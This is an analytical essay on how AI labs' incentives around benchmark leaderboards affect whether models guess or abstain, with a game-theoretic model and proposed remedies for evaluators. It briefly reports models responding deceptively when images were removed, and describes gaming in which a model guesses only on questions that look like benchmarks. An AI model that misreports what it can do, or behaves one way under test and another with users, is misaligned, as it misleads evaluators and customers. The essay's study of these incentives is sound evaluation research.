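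Knowing its exact position would help a trailing lab only if it were extremely close to the lead. If it knew it was 5.5 questions behind, about an eighth of a percentage point, and could keep guessing at 20 percent confidence until it took the lead, its chance of ever succeeding would be (0.2/0.8)⁶, or about 1 in 4,000.

Labs would also find it hard to adjust their models this finely. A lab largely sets a model's guessing policy in training, before it knows where the model will rank. Instructions can change the policy later, as the SimpleQA results showed, but the evaluator writes the test prompt and usually runs all the questions without telling the lab how the model is doing. Models also follow stated thresholds only roughly, so a lab that can't get its model to follow a 75 percent threshold is unlikely to gain much by aiming for 49.3 percent instead of 50.

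### Which leaderboards are exposed?

A large test of separate facts, run once by an outside evaluator, is the least exposed. AA-Omniscience is close to this. It has 3,000 questions and a standard error of at most 1.8 points if errors are independent. Its top three net scores were 54, 48 and 46. Luck might easily reverse second and third place, but deliberate long shots would be a poor way for the third model to move up.

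Luck matters more on small tests. With 40 questions, the standard error can be almost 16 points, so a lab that is ten points behind has a realistic chance of winning. Taking independent long shots would still reduce that chance, unless the lab knew it was within a question or two of the lead. No selection rule makes up for having too few questions. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that the minimum number of events needed to find a nearly best forecaster grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error requires about four times as many events.

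The greater danger comes from questions whose answers are right or wrong together. A benchmark has far fewer independent questions than its length suggests if it takes hundreds from one source with an unusual convention, or asks for many forecasts that all depend on one election. The risk is especially high when a forecasting leaderboard publishes standings while events are still unresolved, because a trailing lab can see how far behind it is and choose a bet large enough to close the gap.

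Private testing makes this worse. Suppose the answers to a group of questions depend on which of five equally likely assumptions is correct. One model that guesses has a 20 percent chance of getting the group right, but a lab that may test five models privately can try a different assumption in each and release the one that scores best. A penalty for wrong answers wouldn't deter the lab, because the four penalized models would never appear on the leaderboard.

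On most large benchmarks, a lab that wants to take a risk has better options than having its model guess wildly. Gaba and colleagues find that when a contest has few winners, it also helps contestants to make their results less correlated with everyone else's. A lab could do this by trying an unusual training method, which might fail but needn't make the model more willing to guess.

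## Can one lab adopt abstention-aware metrics alone?

On a large benchmark that uses net score, even a lab that cares only about its rank gains little from wild guesses. But most leaderboards don't use net score, so a lab that teaches its model to abstain may fall behind rivals whose models guess. Whether a lab can reasonably adopt an abstention-aware metric before its rivals do depends partly on what adoption involves.

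A lab can report an abstention-aware metric on its own by publishing how often its model is wrong and how often it abstains. This takes little effort and leaves the model unchanged. A lab can also train its model to abstain when unsure, but this usually lowers its accuracy, so it may not benefit the lab while leaderboards keep their current scoring rules. Only an evaluator can change the headline score that decides a leaderboard's order, and doing so changes every lab's incentives at once.

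### A game with two labs

In an illustrative game with made-up numbers, two equally able labs each decide whether their model guesses or abstains when unsure. The total rank reward, *V*, is 10. The lab that leads an abstention-aware ranking gets a share of it, λ (lambda), set here at 0.2, and the leader on accuracy gets the rest.

If the labs make the same choice, they tie on both rankings and each gets 5. If they choose differently, the lab that guesses leads on accuracy and gets 8, while the lab that abstains gets 2. Abstaining also brings a benefit *u* from customers who value reliability whatever the rankings show. A lab's payoffs are therefore:

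| Lab's choice | If its rival guesses | If its rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | *V*/2 = 5 | (1 − λ)*V* = 8 |
| Abstain | λ*V* + *u* = 2 + *u* | *V*/2 + *u* = 5 + *u* |

The outcome depends on *u* and λ. Each middle column below shows the payoff from abstaining, followed by the payoff from guessing.

| Case | If its rival guesses | If its rival abstains | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
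| *u* is always 1 | 3 against 5 | 6 against 8 | Both guess |
| *u* is 1 for a lone adopter and 4 if both adopt | 3 against 5 | 9 against 8 | Both guess, or both abstain |
| *u* is always 4 | 6 against 5 | 9 against 8 | Both abstain |
| *u* is always 1, but λ is 0.5 | 6 against 5 | 6 against 5 | Both abstain |

When *u* is always 1, the labs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would get 6 if both abstained and only 5 if both guessed, but guessing is the better choice whatever the other lab does. A promise to abstain doesn't solve this, because a lab that breaks the promise gets 8 instead of 6.

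If *u* rises to 4 when both labs adopt, a lab that expects its rival to abstain wants to abstain too. The labs then need only a way to switch together, and neither has a reason to switch back. In the last two cases they don't need to coordinate, because one lab gains by abstaining alone.

Abstaining beats guessing if *u* is greater than (½ − λ)*V*, which is 3 when λ is 0.2. The condition is the same whether the rival guesses or abstains. So if *u* and λ don't depend on what the rival does, a lab gains either by abstaining alone or by breaking any agreement to abstain. Coordination without enforcement helps only if adoption by one lab makes abstaining more valuable to the other. λ needn't reach 0.5 for abstaining to be better, since anything above 0.4 is enough when *u* is 1.

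Labs have another way out of the dilemma because they release models repeatedly. Suppose both abstain until one of them guesses, after which both guess forever. The lab that guesses first gains 2 on that release and loses 1 on every later one. Abstaining is therefore worthwhile if each release matters to the lab at least two-thirds as much as the one before. But each lab would have to notice when the other started guessing, and a lab that expected to drop out of the race soon would have little reason to keep abstaining.

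### Could adoption encourage more adoption?

Economists have studied a similar problem with technical standards. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) examines whether the benefits of sharing a standard can trap an industry in an inferior one. It finds that they can't if the firms have identical preferences and complete information. With incomplete information, the industry can stay with the old standard even when a better one is available, a result the paper calls excess inertia.

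In the case where *u* rises from 1 to 4, one lab can start the change without an agreement if it begins abstaining publicly and can't easily reverse the decision. Its rival can then get 9 by following or 8 by guessing, so it follows. The first lab can predict this, so it abstains and gets 9 instead of 5.

Now suppose the first lab isn't sure that its rival's customers value reliability enough for the rival to follow. The first lab gets 9 if the rival follows and 3 if it doesn't, so moving first beats the present payoff of 5 only if the chance of being followed is above one in three. If each lab thinks the chance is one in four, neither moves, even if both would have followed. The situation is worse if the labs must choose at the same time, because each then has to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will abstain.

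Farrell and Saloner also examined how far communication can overcome inertia. In this game, a lab's promise to follow wouldn't be very convincing, because a lab that intended to keep guessing would make the same promise. It would get 8 if its rival abstained alone.

Wider adoption may not raise *u* at all. The standards literature relies on network externalities, which Margolis describes as changes in the benefit a person gets from a good when the number of other users changes. A telephone is more useful when more people have one, but a person who gets an honest "I don't know" from one chatbot gains nothing directly when another chatbot gives the same reply.

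Indirect effects are more plausible. Software that sends unanswered questions to a search engine or a human expert would be a better investment if every major model abstained in a recognizable way. Customers might also be less likely to see "I don't know" as a weakness if every model said it. λ could rise because a net-score ranking is more useful to customers when all the major labs take it seriously, and reporters may be more likely to quote a number that every lab publishes.

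*u* could also fall as more labs adopt. The only lab offering a cautious model might attract every customer who wants one, then lose that advantage once its rival copied it. Suppose *u* is 4 for a lone adopter and 1 if both adopt. One lab then abstains and gets 6, while the other guesses and gets 8, and neither gains by switching. Similarly, in Rysman's model of competing standards, firms in very competitive markets preferred to differentiate themselves from rivals even when the benefits of a common standard were large. If AI labs split this way, customers might have a choice between cautious and bold models, which would be better than having only bold ones.

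### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

Labs often publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the accuracy and error rate of several models on SimpleQA without web access. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 8 |
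| GPT-5-thinking, its successor | 55% | 40% | 5% | 15 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini, its successor | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

Without any agreement among labs, OpenAI released the new small model even though it was two points less accurate than the old one. The larger model changed much less and still answered 95 percent of the questions. When it didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. It may have changed less because it competes for first place on leaderboards and the small one doesn't. But abstaining could also prevent many more errors in the small model, which could answer far fewer questions correctly.

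OpenAI also trained GPT-5-thinking to admit failure. It gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, such as coding without the necessary network access, and rewarded it for saying that it couldn't finish them. When researchers removed the images from questions about them, GPT-5-thinking responded deceptively 9 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for o3. On AbstentionBench questions that called for abstention, the abstention rate rose only from 44 to 53 percent.

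Anthropic went further in its reporting by making net score "a primary metric" in the honesty section of its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. It applied the metric to a revised version of SimpleQA, an internal set of difficult questions, and AA-Omniscience. When Anthropic set the model to spend more effort on each question, the model gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score fell. A lab seeking the highest accuracy would therefore choose a different effort setting from one seeking the highest net score.

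Anthropic kept the measure for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that model's system card. Mythos Preview answered 60.1 percent of the internal questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9 percent. It got the remaining 27 percent wrong, for a net score of about 33.

These examples show that a lab can report errors and abstentions without other labs doing the same. They are weaker evidence that reporting changes a lab's incentives, because system cards are long technical documents and the labs choose what goes into them. A lab may also prefer whichever metric makes its models look better. Shortly before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its Opus 4.5 model trailed Google's best by 11 points on AA-Omniscience accuracy but by only three on net score.

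Other labs can also ignore the distinction between abstaining and answering wrongly. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* counts questions a model didn't attempt separately from wrong answers, and says that a good model would keep wrong answers to a minimum. Kalai and colleagues note that labs often quote SimpleQA's accuracy as the headline figure, and cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

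### How the standings have moved

AA-Omniscience gives a more independent view, because Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each led in net score since the benchmark's launch. Every row in the table uses the original questions except the last, for which Artificial Analysis replaced many of them. Hallucination rates are again a share of the questions a model didn't get right.

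| Period | Highest net score | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | 36% | about 49% |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, 13 | 54% | 88% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5, 43 | 65% | about 63% |
| Later in 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | at most 65% | at most about 60% |
| After the October 2026 revision | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | about 59% | 11% |

At launch, the labs seemed to be following different strategies. Jackson and colleagues attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and OpenAI's and xAI's high rankings mainly to accuracy. This roughly matches the case in the game where a lone adopter benefits from being different, though the labs may have trained their models differently without considering their rivals.

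The strategies didn't last. Google's leading model had a hallucination rate of 88 percent in early 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Its successor's rate after October was 11 percent. xAI's rate fell from 64 percent for Grok 4 to 17 percent for Grok 4.20, which Artificial Analysis listed as the lowest of any model in spring 2026. OpenAI's fell from 81 percent for GPT-5 to 51 percent for GPT-5.1, released three months later.

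Anthropic's leading models moved in the other direction. On the original questions, their hallucination rate rose from about 49 percent for Claude 4.1 Opus to about 73 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. The newer model still made fewer errors, about 24 per 100 questions compared with 31, because it answered many more questions correctly. But when it didn't answer correctly, it was less likely to have abstained. The effort setting could be part of the reason, since Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.1 at maximum effort and Anthropic had found that extra effort led Opus 4.6 to give more wrong answers.

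The change of questions probably doesn't explain Google's improvement. Fable 5.1's net score was 43 on Jackson and colleagues' original questions and 46 on the new ones, and its accuracy rose by only one point.

Google and xAI both cut their hallucination rates sharply while rivals continued to guess. This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the game, where no lab ever gains by abstaining. It doesn't prove that abstaining helps a lab on accuracy leaderboards, because the AA-Omniscience prompt instructs models to answer only if they are confident. A model could follow that instruction and still guess on every other benchmark.

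A lab could also rank first on a metric that doesn't reflect how useful its model is. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 percent, probably because it answered very few questions. If customers had rewarded that ranking, the lab would have benefited from its model's abstentions even though the model was of little use.

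### Has abstaining cost labs their rank?

The Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's main ranking, has factored in abstention since version 4.0 in early 2026. VentureBeat reports that AA-Omniscience accuracy and hallucination rate each made up 6.25 percent of that version's score. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* lists the top three models as GPT-5.2 with 51 points, Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48.

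Claude ranked second and Gemini third because the index gave credit for abstaining. Gemini had an accuracy of 54 percent and a hallucination rate of 88 percent, while Claude had 43 and 58 percent. Subtracting each hallucination rate from 100 and applying the weights gives Claude 5.3 index points from this benchmark and Gemini 4.1. If the benchmark's whole 12.5 percent weight had gone to accuracy, Claude would have earned 5.4 points and Gemini 6.8. Gemini's total would then have been about 50.6, ahead of Claude's at about 49. This assumes that both models would have answered the same way under the other rule.

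In that case, a model that abstained more gained a place because an evaluator had changed its scoring. But by version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis had changed the weights to the current 10 percent for accuracy and 5 percent for hallucination rate. For the earlier example of a model with 60 percent accuracy and a 30 percent hallucination rate, this lowered the confidence threshold from about 91 percent to about 67 percent, so the index now rewards many answers that version 4.0 would have penalized.

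The smaller weight can still matter near the top of the index. AA-Omniscience contributes about 10.4 index points to Gemini 4 Carbon's score and about 8.4 to Claude Fable 5.1's. If the full 15 percent depended on accuracy, Fable would lead Carbon by about 1.4 points on this benchmark instead of trailing by two.

Carbon isn't in the top three when models are ranked by accuracy alone, but abstaining may not be the main reason. Artificial Analysis's figures imply that about 36 of every 100 Carbon responses were neither wrong nor fully right. To match Fable's 68 percent, Carbon would need to get nine of those 36 right, or one in four. If its extra guesses were right only about 9 percent of the time, like GPT-5-mini's, it would gain about three points and still be about six behind Fable.

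The top models on the main index have often done well on both measures. Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 nearly five points ahead of any other lab's best model, and Artificial Analysis (2026) still ranked an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, first in August. These two models also had the highest accuracy and net scores on AA-Omniscience in mid-2026. Their success can't show whether abstaining helped or hurt, because they also knew more than their rivals.

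Rankings also can't show whether a lab lost customers because its model abstained. A useful test would compare two versions of the same model, at the same price, that differed only in how readily they abstained. Whether one lab can adopt abstention-aware metrics alone depends on this effect on customers, which is *u* in the game.

### Would open rubrics remove the dilemma?

In the game, a lab must use the same policy on every test. Kalai and colleagues argue that open rubrics remove this constraint, because a model can guess on questions with instructions to guess, as GPT-5-mini did, and abstain on questions with a penalty for errors.

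Suppose *u* is 1, and one lab in the game trains such an adaptable model while its rival trains a model that always guesses. The two labs tie on accuracy and split the 8 points of reward, getting 4 each. The first lab also gets 2 for leading the abstention-aware ranking and 1 from the customer benefit, so it gets 7 in total while its rival gets 4. If both labs train adaptable models, each gets 6, and a lab that went back to always guessing would again get 4. The dilemma disappears even though *u* and λ are as low as they were in the first case.

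The argument's weakness is that most leaderboards don't state their scoring rules, so a model has to infer whether to guess. Instructions differ even within the Intelligence Index. AA-Omniscience tells models to abstain when unsure, but HLE-Diamond, the index's version of Humanity's Last Exam, asks for a confidence level that doesn't affect the score.

A lab can solve part of the problem alone. When it runs a benchmark for its own launch announcement, it can add an instruction to guess if unsure, and disclose that it did so. The result would more fairly measure what a cautious model knows. But readers could compare it with a rival's result only if both labs had used the instruction, and a lab can't add the instruction to a test that an outside evaluator runs.

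A lab might also train its model to recognize questions that look like benchmarks and guess on those, while abstaining in ordinary conversation. That would protect its rank without any change to the leaderboards, but it would be benchmark-specific effort and would make the scores a worse guide to how the model behaves with customers. Open rubrics achieve the same result honestly, because everyone can see why the model behaved differently.

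### Who could help labs change together?

Evaluators have the most direct influence, since they can raise λ without needing labs to agree. In OpenAI's announcement of their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues call on evaluators to rework the main benchmarks instead of only adding a few tests that reward abstention. OpenAI would have less need to ask for this publicly if it expected to gain from training its own models to abstain while other labs stayed the same.

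Artificial Analysis has done some of what they ask by launching AA-Omniscience and including it in its main index. Rysman's model, in which a planner could end the delay in adoption by eliminating one of two competing standards, suggests a stronger step: an evaluator could stop publishing a separate accuracy ranking. Artificial Analysis still publishes one for AA-Omniscience, so a lab that leads only on accuracy can advertise that. An evaluator that dropped its accuracy ranking might lose readers to a competitor that kept one, so evaluators could face a coordination problem of their own.

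Large buyers could raise *u* by giving contracts to labs whose models make few errors. The cost depends on which version of the game is more realistic. If *u* is always 1, buyers would have to add slightly more than 2 to each lab's benefit for as long as they wanted the labs to abstain. If *u* rises to 4 when both labs abstain, buyers could instead guarantee slightly more than 2 to any lab that abstained alone. Both labs would then abstain, so the buyers would never have to pay.

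Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, helped Artificial Analysis revise a test of legal work so that a task receives no credit if the result contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. The test isn't part of the Intelligence Index, but it could influence law firms that are choosing a model. Artificial Analysis also publishes rankings for particular professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives business knowledge, as measured by AA-Omniscience, 25 percent of the weight in the index for finance and accounting. A ranking of this kind could raise λ among customers for whom errors are expensive, if it penalizes wrong answers rather than only counting right ones.

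A standards body could make the labs' reports comparable by setting a shared definition of hallucination rate. OpenAI's system card divides wrong answers by all questions, which gives GPT-5-thinking a rate of 40 percent. Under Artificial Analysis's definition, the same results would give 89 percent. A customer who compared one lab's figure with another's could easily choose the less reliable model. Labs should find it easier to agree on a definition than on a shared abstention policy, because a definition would not require them to change their training.

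Governments could require labs to publish errors and abstentions under such a definition, or limit errors in the models they buy. Purchasing rules would raise *u* directly. A disclosure rule would raise λ only if customers, investors or reporters used the new figures. A lab that expected them to keep looking at accuracy would have no more reason than before to make its models abstain.

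## What can a benchmark's designer change so that reliability pays?

An evaluator controls the test, though seldom the rewards that customers and investors give the top-ranked lab. It can change the scoring so that reliable models do better, for example by penalizing wrong answers, and it can make the score harder to game. A penalty for errors does little good if a lab can regain the lost points by preparing for the test or entering copies of its model. Researchers have proposed both kinds of change but have tried most of them only in simulations or on small models.

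### Giving every model the same preparation

Under tune-before-test, the evaluator trains every model on the same examples of the test task before scoring it. Chen and colleagues took the method from an earlier paper by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, and worked out how it would change labs' incentives.

The method relies on diminishing returns to preparation. For example, if each doubling of training steps adds one point to a model's score, a model that scores two points below its rival after equal training needs two more doublings to catch up, or four times as many steps as its rival.

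| Steps the evaluator gives both models | Total the weaker model needs | Extra steps for its lab | Cost at $1,000 a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 30 | $30,000 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | $3 million |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 | $30 million |

If the higher place pays $10 million more, overtaking is worthwhile in the first two rows but not in the third. The common training also outweighs anything a lab did beforehand. A lab that had secretly trained for 30 steps would draw level in the first row, but in the third it would have 10,030 steps against 10,000, an advantage of 0.004 points.

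Chen and colleagues' condition for an equilibrium without gaming was that, for every pair of neighboring labs, overtaking the higher one must cost the lower one at least as much as the gap in their rewards. They prove that adding common training never lowers that cost. Once the evaluator has added enough to raise the cost above the gap for every pair, no lab gains by gaming, and the models rank in order of underlying quality. The proof relies on diminishing returns and on the earlier assumption that the extra preparation a weaker model needs doesn't shrink as the target score rises.

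On Winogrande, changing the ranking of the Qwen2.5 models would take 18 extra steps without common training and 384,668 after 3,000 steps of common training (24,000 examples). The researchers calculated both numbers from curves fitted to one family of models, so the second is a prediction about training that nobody has run.

They also estimate that about four common steps would deter a lab that valued a higher place at 1,000 steps of training. That is probably too optimistic. The simplified formula behind the estimate implies that after 500 common steps, even the easiest overtaking would take more than a billion steps, but according to the fitted curves, the 7-billion-parameter model would need 5,890 to match the 14-billion one.

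The assumptions held on the other eight benchmarks, with a few anomalies. On HellaSwag, no amount of extra training let a smaller model match a larger one, so there was no gaming to prevent. Rival labs' best models are probably much closer in quality than these models, which differed greatly in size.

A bigger obstacle is that the evaluator must be able to train each model. Anyone can train an open-weight model, but the leading labs keep their weights secret. The evaluator would have to rely on those labs to offer training as a service, or trust them to do the training themselves without adding anything extra.

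Tune-before-test also measures a model that customers never use, and the tuning could make that model much less reliable. Song and colleagues found that training only on answerable problems made models much worse at abstaining. Common training for a benchmark that counts only right answers could do the same to every model on the leaderboard. An evaluator who wanted to measure abstention would need to include it in the common training, and would then learn how well each model can be taught to abstain rather than how often it abstains for customers.

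### Making labs name their best model in advance

You-Rank-We-Rank, the remedy that Hays and colleagues propose for leaderboards based on votes, deals with labs that enter several copies of a model and benefit from the luckiest. It has three steps:

1. Each lab ranks its own models from best to worst.
2. The platform calculates scores from the votes in the usual way.
3. If a model scores higher than one its lab ranked above it, the platform lowers its score to match.

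Suppose a lab enters two copies of a model whose true score is 1,500. Each copy's measured score is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low, independently of the other's. The lab has to rank one copy first without knowing which will be lucky.

| First-ranked copy | Second-ranked copy | Lab's best score now | Lab's best score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,510 | 1,510 | 1,510 | 1,510 |
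| 1,510 | 1,490 | 1,510 | 1,510 |
| 1,490 | 1,510 | 1,510 | 1,490 |
| 1,490 | 1,490 | 1,490 | 1,490 |
| **Average** | | **1,505** | **1,500** |

Under the present rule, the second copy raises the lab's best score by five points on average. After the correction it adds nothing, because the copy the lab ranked first always has the best score. The platform doesn't have to detect copies, which would be hard when labs keep their models' weights secret.

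A milder correction would leave labs some incentive to enter copies. ICML has experimented with asking authors to rank their own papers, and the method designed for this averages any scores that contradict the author's ranking. In the third row of the table, averaging would give both copies 1,500, so entering a copy would still raise the lab's best score by 2.5 points on average.

The correction doesn't remove a copy's smaller effect, which comes from giving other models a new opponent. But Hays and colleagues prove that if labs rank their models correctly, the correction never increases the largest error in the scores.

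However, labs don't always have a reason to rank their models correctly. Suppose a lab has a closed-weight model with a true strength of 1,450 and an open-weight model with 1,445. Neither can win overall, but the second could lead the ranking of open-weight models. If the lab ranks them truthfully and the stronger model scores only 1,435 through bad luck, the open-weight model can't score above 1,435 either. The lab can avoid this risk by ranking the open-weight model first.

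With enough votes, bad luck of this size becomes rare and lying gains a lab almost nothing. The platform can also apply the correction separately within each ranking, so that a closed-weight model can't lower an open-weight one. If each lab enters one copy of each model, truthful ranking is then the best policy with any number of votes. But two models could then appear in opposite orders on the overall leaderboard and on another leaderboard.

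A lab may also not know which of its models is best. Private testing would help it find out, provided the platform discarded the private votes and scored the released models on new ones. Otherwise, labs could pick versions that scored well by luck, as they could on Arena. Another version of the method ignores the lab's ranking whenever the votes clearly separate two models.

Hays and colleagues tested the method with the simulated votes described earlier, in which a single copy could lift a model seven or more places under Arena's rule. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, the average gain was about zero, although a few models still gained up to about two places. The rankings were also closer to the true order, often by dozens of swaps between neighboring models. They stayed more accurate when labs made mistakes ranking their own models, unless the labs made very many. Real voters may not follow the Bradley-Terry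 model exactly, as the simulated ones do.

The method has a serious weakness on a live leaderboard, where labs can add models at any time. A lab could enter a copy of its model and look at the score. If that copy was unlucky, the lab could enter another and rank that one first. In the example above, half of all copies are lucky, so the lab would need two attempts on average. The platform could require new models to rank below old ones, but that would also hold down a new model that really was better.

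### Hiding the questions and changing them

A lab can prepare for a test only if it can predict what will be on it. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, applies this to a problem that remains even when no questions leak. Evaluators have tests for only some of the abilities that matter to society, and a lab that knows which abilities are tested can neglect the rest.

Suppose four abilities matter equally: math, coding, writing and knowing when to abstain. The evaluator can test only math and coding. A lab has 16 units of effort, and its model's ability in each area is the square root of the effort spent there. If the evaluator announces the two tests, the lab puts 8 units into each, and the model's average across all four abilities is 1.41. If the evaluator says only that it will choose a test at random, and the lab considers all four equally likely, the lab puts 4 units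 into each and the average is 2. The model is better at abstaining in the second case, even though the evaluator has no test for it.

This works only while the lab overestimates what the evaluator can test. A lab that correctly guessed there was no abstention test would ignore abstention. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is limited by how far the lab's beliefs about the test differ from what society values. If the evaluator announces an incomplete set of tasks, the best outcome is not guaranteed.

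A score based on one randomly chosen task is very noisy. Using more tasks makes the ranking steadier, but if the leaderboard is updated regularly, labs also learn more about what the evaluator tests. The next table shows this trade-off for an invented leaderboard with 1,000 possible tasks, where a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points. The lab's initial belief carries as much weight as one observation of each task, so after *m* observations, the evaluator's past choices have a weight of *m* / (*m* + 1,000) in the lab's expectations.

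| Tasks per update | Noise in the score | Share of belief based on past tests, after 50 updates | Long-run share if the evaluator changes a tenth of the test each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 6 points | 33% | 9% |
| 100 | 2 points | 83% | 50% |

In the last column, the lab learns less because its older observations go out of date. The evaluator has to shift toward kinds of task that test abilities it has neglected, not just write new questions of the same kind. Truong and colleagues suggest looking for these abilities through users' reports of failures and regular audits. This takes work, and they note that Stanford's HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

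They also derive the number of tasks that minimizes the sum of the score's variance and the long-run leakage:

*k*\* = σ*a* / (√*a* − σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation across tasks, and *a* is the number of possible tasks multiplied by the share of the test that changes each time. In the example, σ is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and *a* is 100, so the formula's best number of tasks is about two. But a score based on two tasks would have a standard deviation of 14 points, too large to rank models a few points apart. The formula gives variance and leakage equal weight. An evaluator who cared about the order near the top would use many more tasks and accept more leakage.

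The evidence comes from a simulation by Truong and colleagues, who reduced the results of 48 models on 13,542 MMLU-Pro questions to eight underlying skills and let the simulated evaluator test only four. With a random test, labs that knew about all eight skills came close to the best outcome for society. With published tasks they didn't, no matter how many the evaluator published. Labs that knew about fewer skills did less well under the random test, so keeping the test secret can't make up for what a lab doesn't know. Over 200 rounds, the harm from leakage kept growing if the test never changed, but peaked and then declined if the evaluator updated it. The worst policy was to reveal many tasks and update rarely, which the researchers say is how many benchmarks work by default.

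Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a test. In a companion paper, *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong and colleagues recommend hiding a benchmark's questions and answers but publishing what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. They model this on the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

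AI tests leak more easily than the SAT. A student remembers a few questions, but an evaluator testing a commercial model has to send every question to the lab's computers, where the lab could record it. A company that runs a secret test might also play favorites if it sells consulting or access to the labs it ranks.

An evaluator who wants models to abstain when unsure should hide the questions but publish the scoring rule. A lab can't respond to a penalty it doesn't know about, and open rubrics work only if the model is told the penalty too. This conflicts with the companion paper, which lists scoring thresholds among the things to hide.

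### Requiring the right answer every time

Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency, one part of reliability, had hardly improved in two years, and an ordinary accuracy score gives labs little reason to work on it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that scores consistency directly. The Google researchers wrote 544 easy prompts in families of four close variants. In one prompt, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

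The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they scored between 80.5 and 92.4 percent, averaging 86 percent. Each of the five could solve every family at least some of the time, so the problem was inconsistency. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

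These figures probably exaggerate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. The researchers kept a prompt idea only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also looked for failures that people would find absurd.

A consistency score rewards a lab more for removing its model's last few errors. If errors are independent, a model that is right 96 percent of the time gets four answers in a row right 85 percent of the time, and one that is right 98 percent of the time does so 92 percent of the time. A two-point difference in accuracy therefore becomes a seven-point difference in the score.

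Requiring a model to be right four times in a row also separates models with the same accuracy. Suppose one model always gets the same 75 percent of questions right and always fails the rest, while another has a 75 percent chance on every question. Under this rule, the first scores 75 percent and the second scores 32 percent. The first is more useful to a customer, who can learn which tasks not to give it.

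Evaluators can find such differences without writing a new benchmark. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested models on several wordings of each question from six existing benchmarks, including SimpleQA and MMLU. It classed a question as reliable if the model was right on every wording, brittle if right on only some, and absent if right on none. Ordinary accuracy doesn't separate reliable questions from brittle ones.

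Consistency is only half of reliability as defined here. Requiring consistency makes guessing less rewarding, since a model with a 20 percent chance of being right would get four independent answers right only once in 625 attempts on average. But the model still gets no credit for abstaining.

### Would labs game a consistency score?

Humanity's First Exam came out on November 24, 2026, so it is too early to know how labs will respond to it. Labs could clearly still game it in some ways. The researchers published about a fifth of the prompts and a list of categories, so a lab could train on thousands of similar picture puzzles. That would be gaming unless the model also became better at reading charts or counting boxes in a warehouse.

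A lab could also make its model less random, so that it gives the same answer each time. If a model answers a question correctly three times in four, always giving its most common answer makes it right every time. This is a real improvement if customers get it too. But a lab could get the same benchmark result by having the model answer many times and take a vote, then offer customers a cheaper version that answers once. A rule that labs must submit the model and settings they sell, like the one Arena adopted after the Llama 4 case, would help prevent this.

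Variants make it harder to copy a fixed answer, because the right answer changes with the question. Luck is a bigger problem, because the exam has only 136 families, and at a score of 86 percent the standard error could be as high as three points. Labs with neighboring scores may be ranked in the wrong order, and a lab that privately tested several versions could benefit from choosing the best.

Google is both evaluator and competitor in this case. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that a rival's model came first. That is some reassurance against favoritism, but Google's researchers still know the hidden prompts, and other labs have to trust that the teams training Google's models don't see them.

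*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes Google's three-week public contest, which offers $50,000 in prizes for new tasks that the best models still get wrong. Adding the winning tasks to the exam would resemble the correction that Truong and colleagues recommend, although it would favor striking failures over common ones.

### Which remedies can an evaluator adopt alone?

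The table compares the four remedies with the penalty for wrong answers discussed earlier.

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it leaves open | Can one evaluator adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tune-before-test | Unequal preparation for the test | Reliability lost in the common training | Only for models it can train |
| You-Rank-We-Rank | Copies entered for luck | Copies entered one after another; tuning to voters' tastes | Yes, if labs will rank their models |
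| Hidden, changing tests | Training for known tasks | Gradual leaks, noisy scores, distrust | Yes, if it can keep adding tasks |
| Consistency score | Models that are right only sometimes | Guessing; settings that customers don't get | Yes, but it needs more runs |
| Penalty for wrong answers, stated in the prompt | Guessing when unsure | Preparation for the test | Yes |

Only the last two directly reward reliability. Tune-before-test and You-Rank-We-Rank protect whatever the score already measures, so on an accuracy leaderboard they would rank models more fairly, but models would still gain by guessing. Hidden tests could encourage reliability indirectly if labs expect questions about it. Reweighting questions and awarding the prize by lottery also depend on a score that already gives credit for abstaining.

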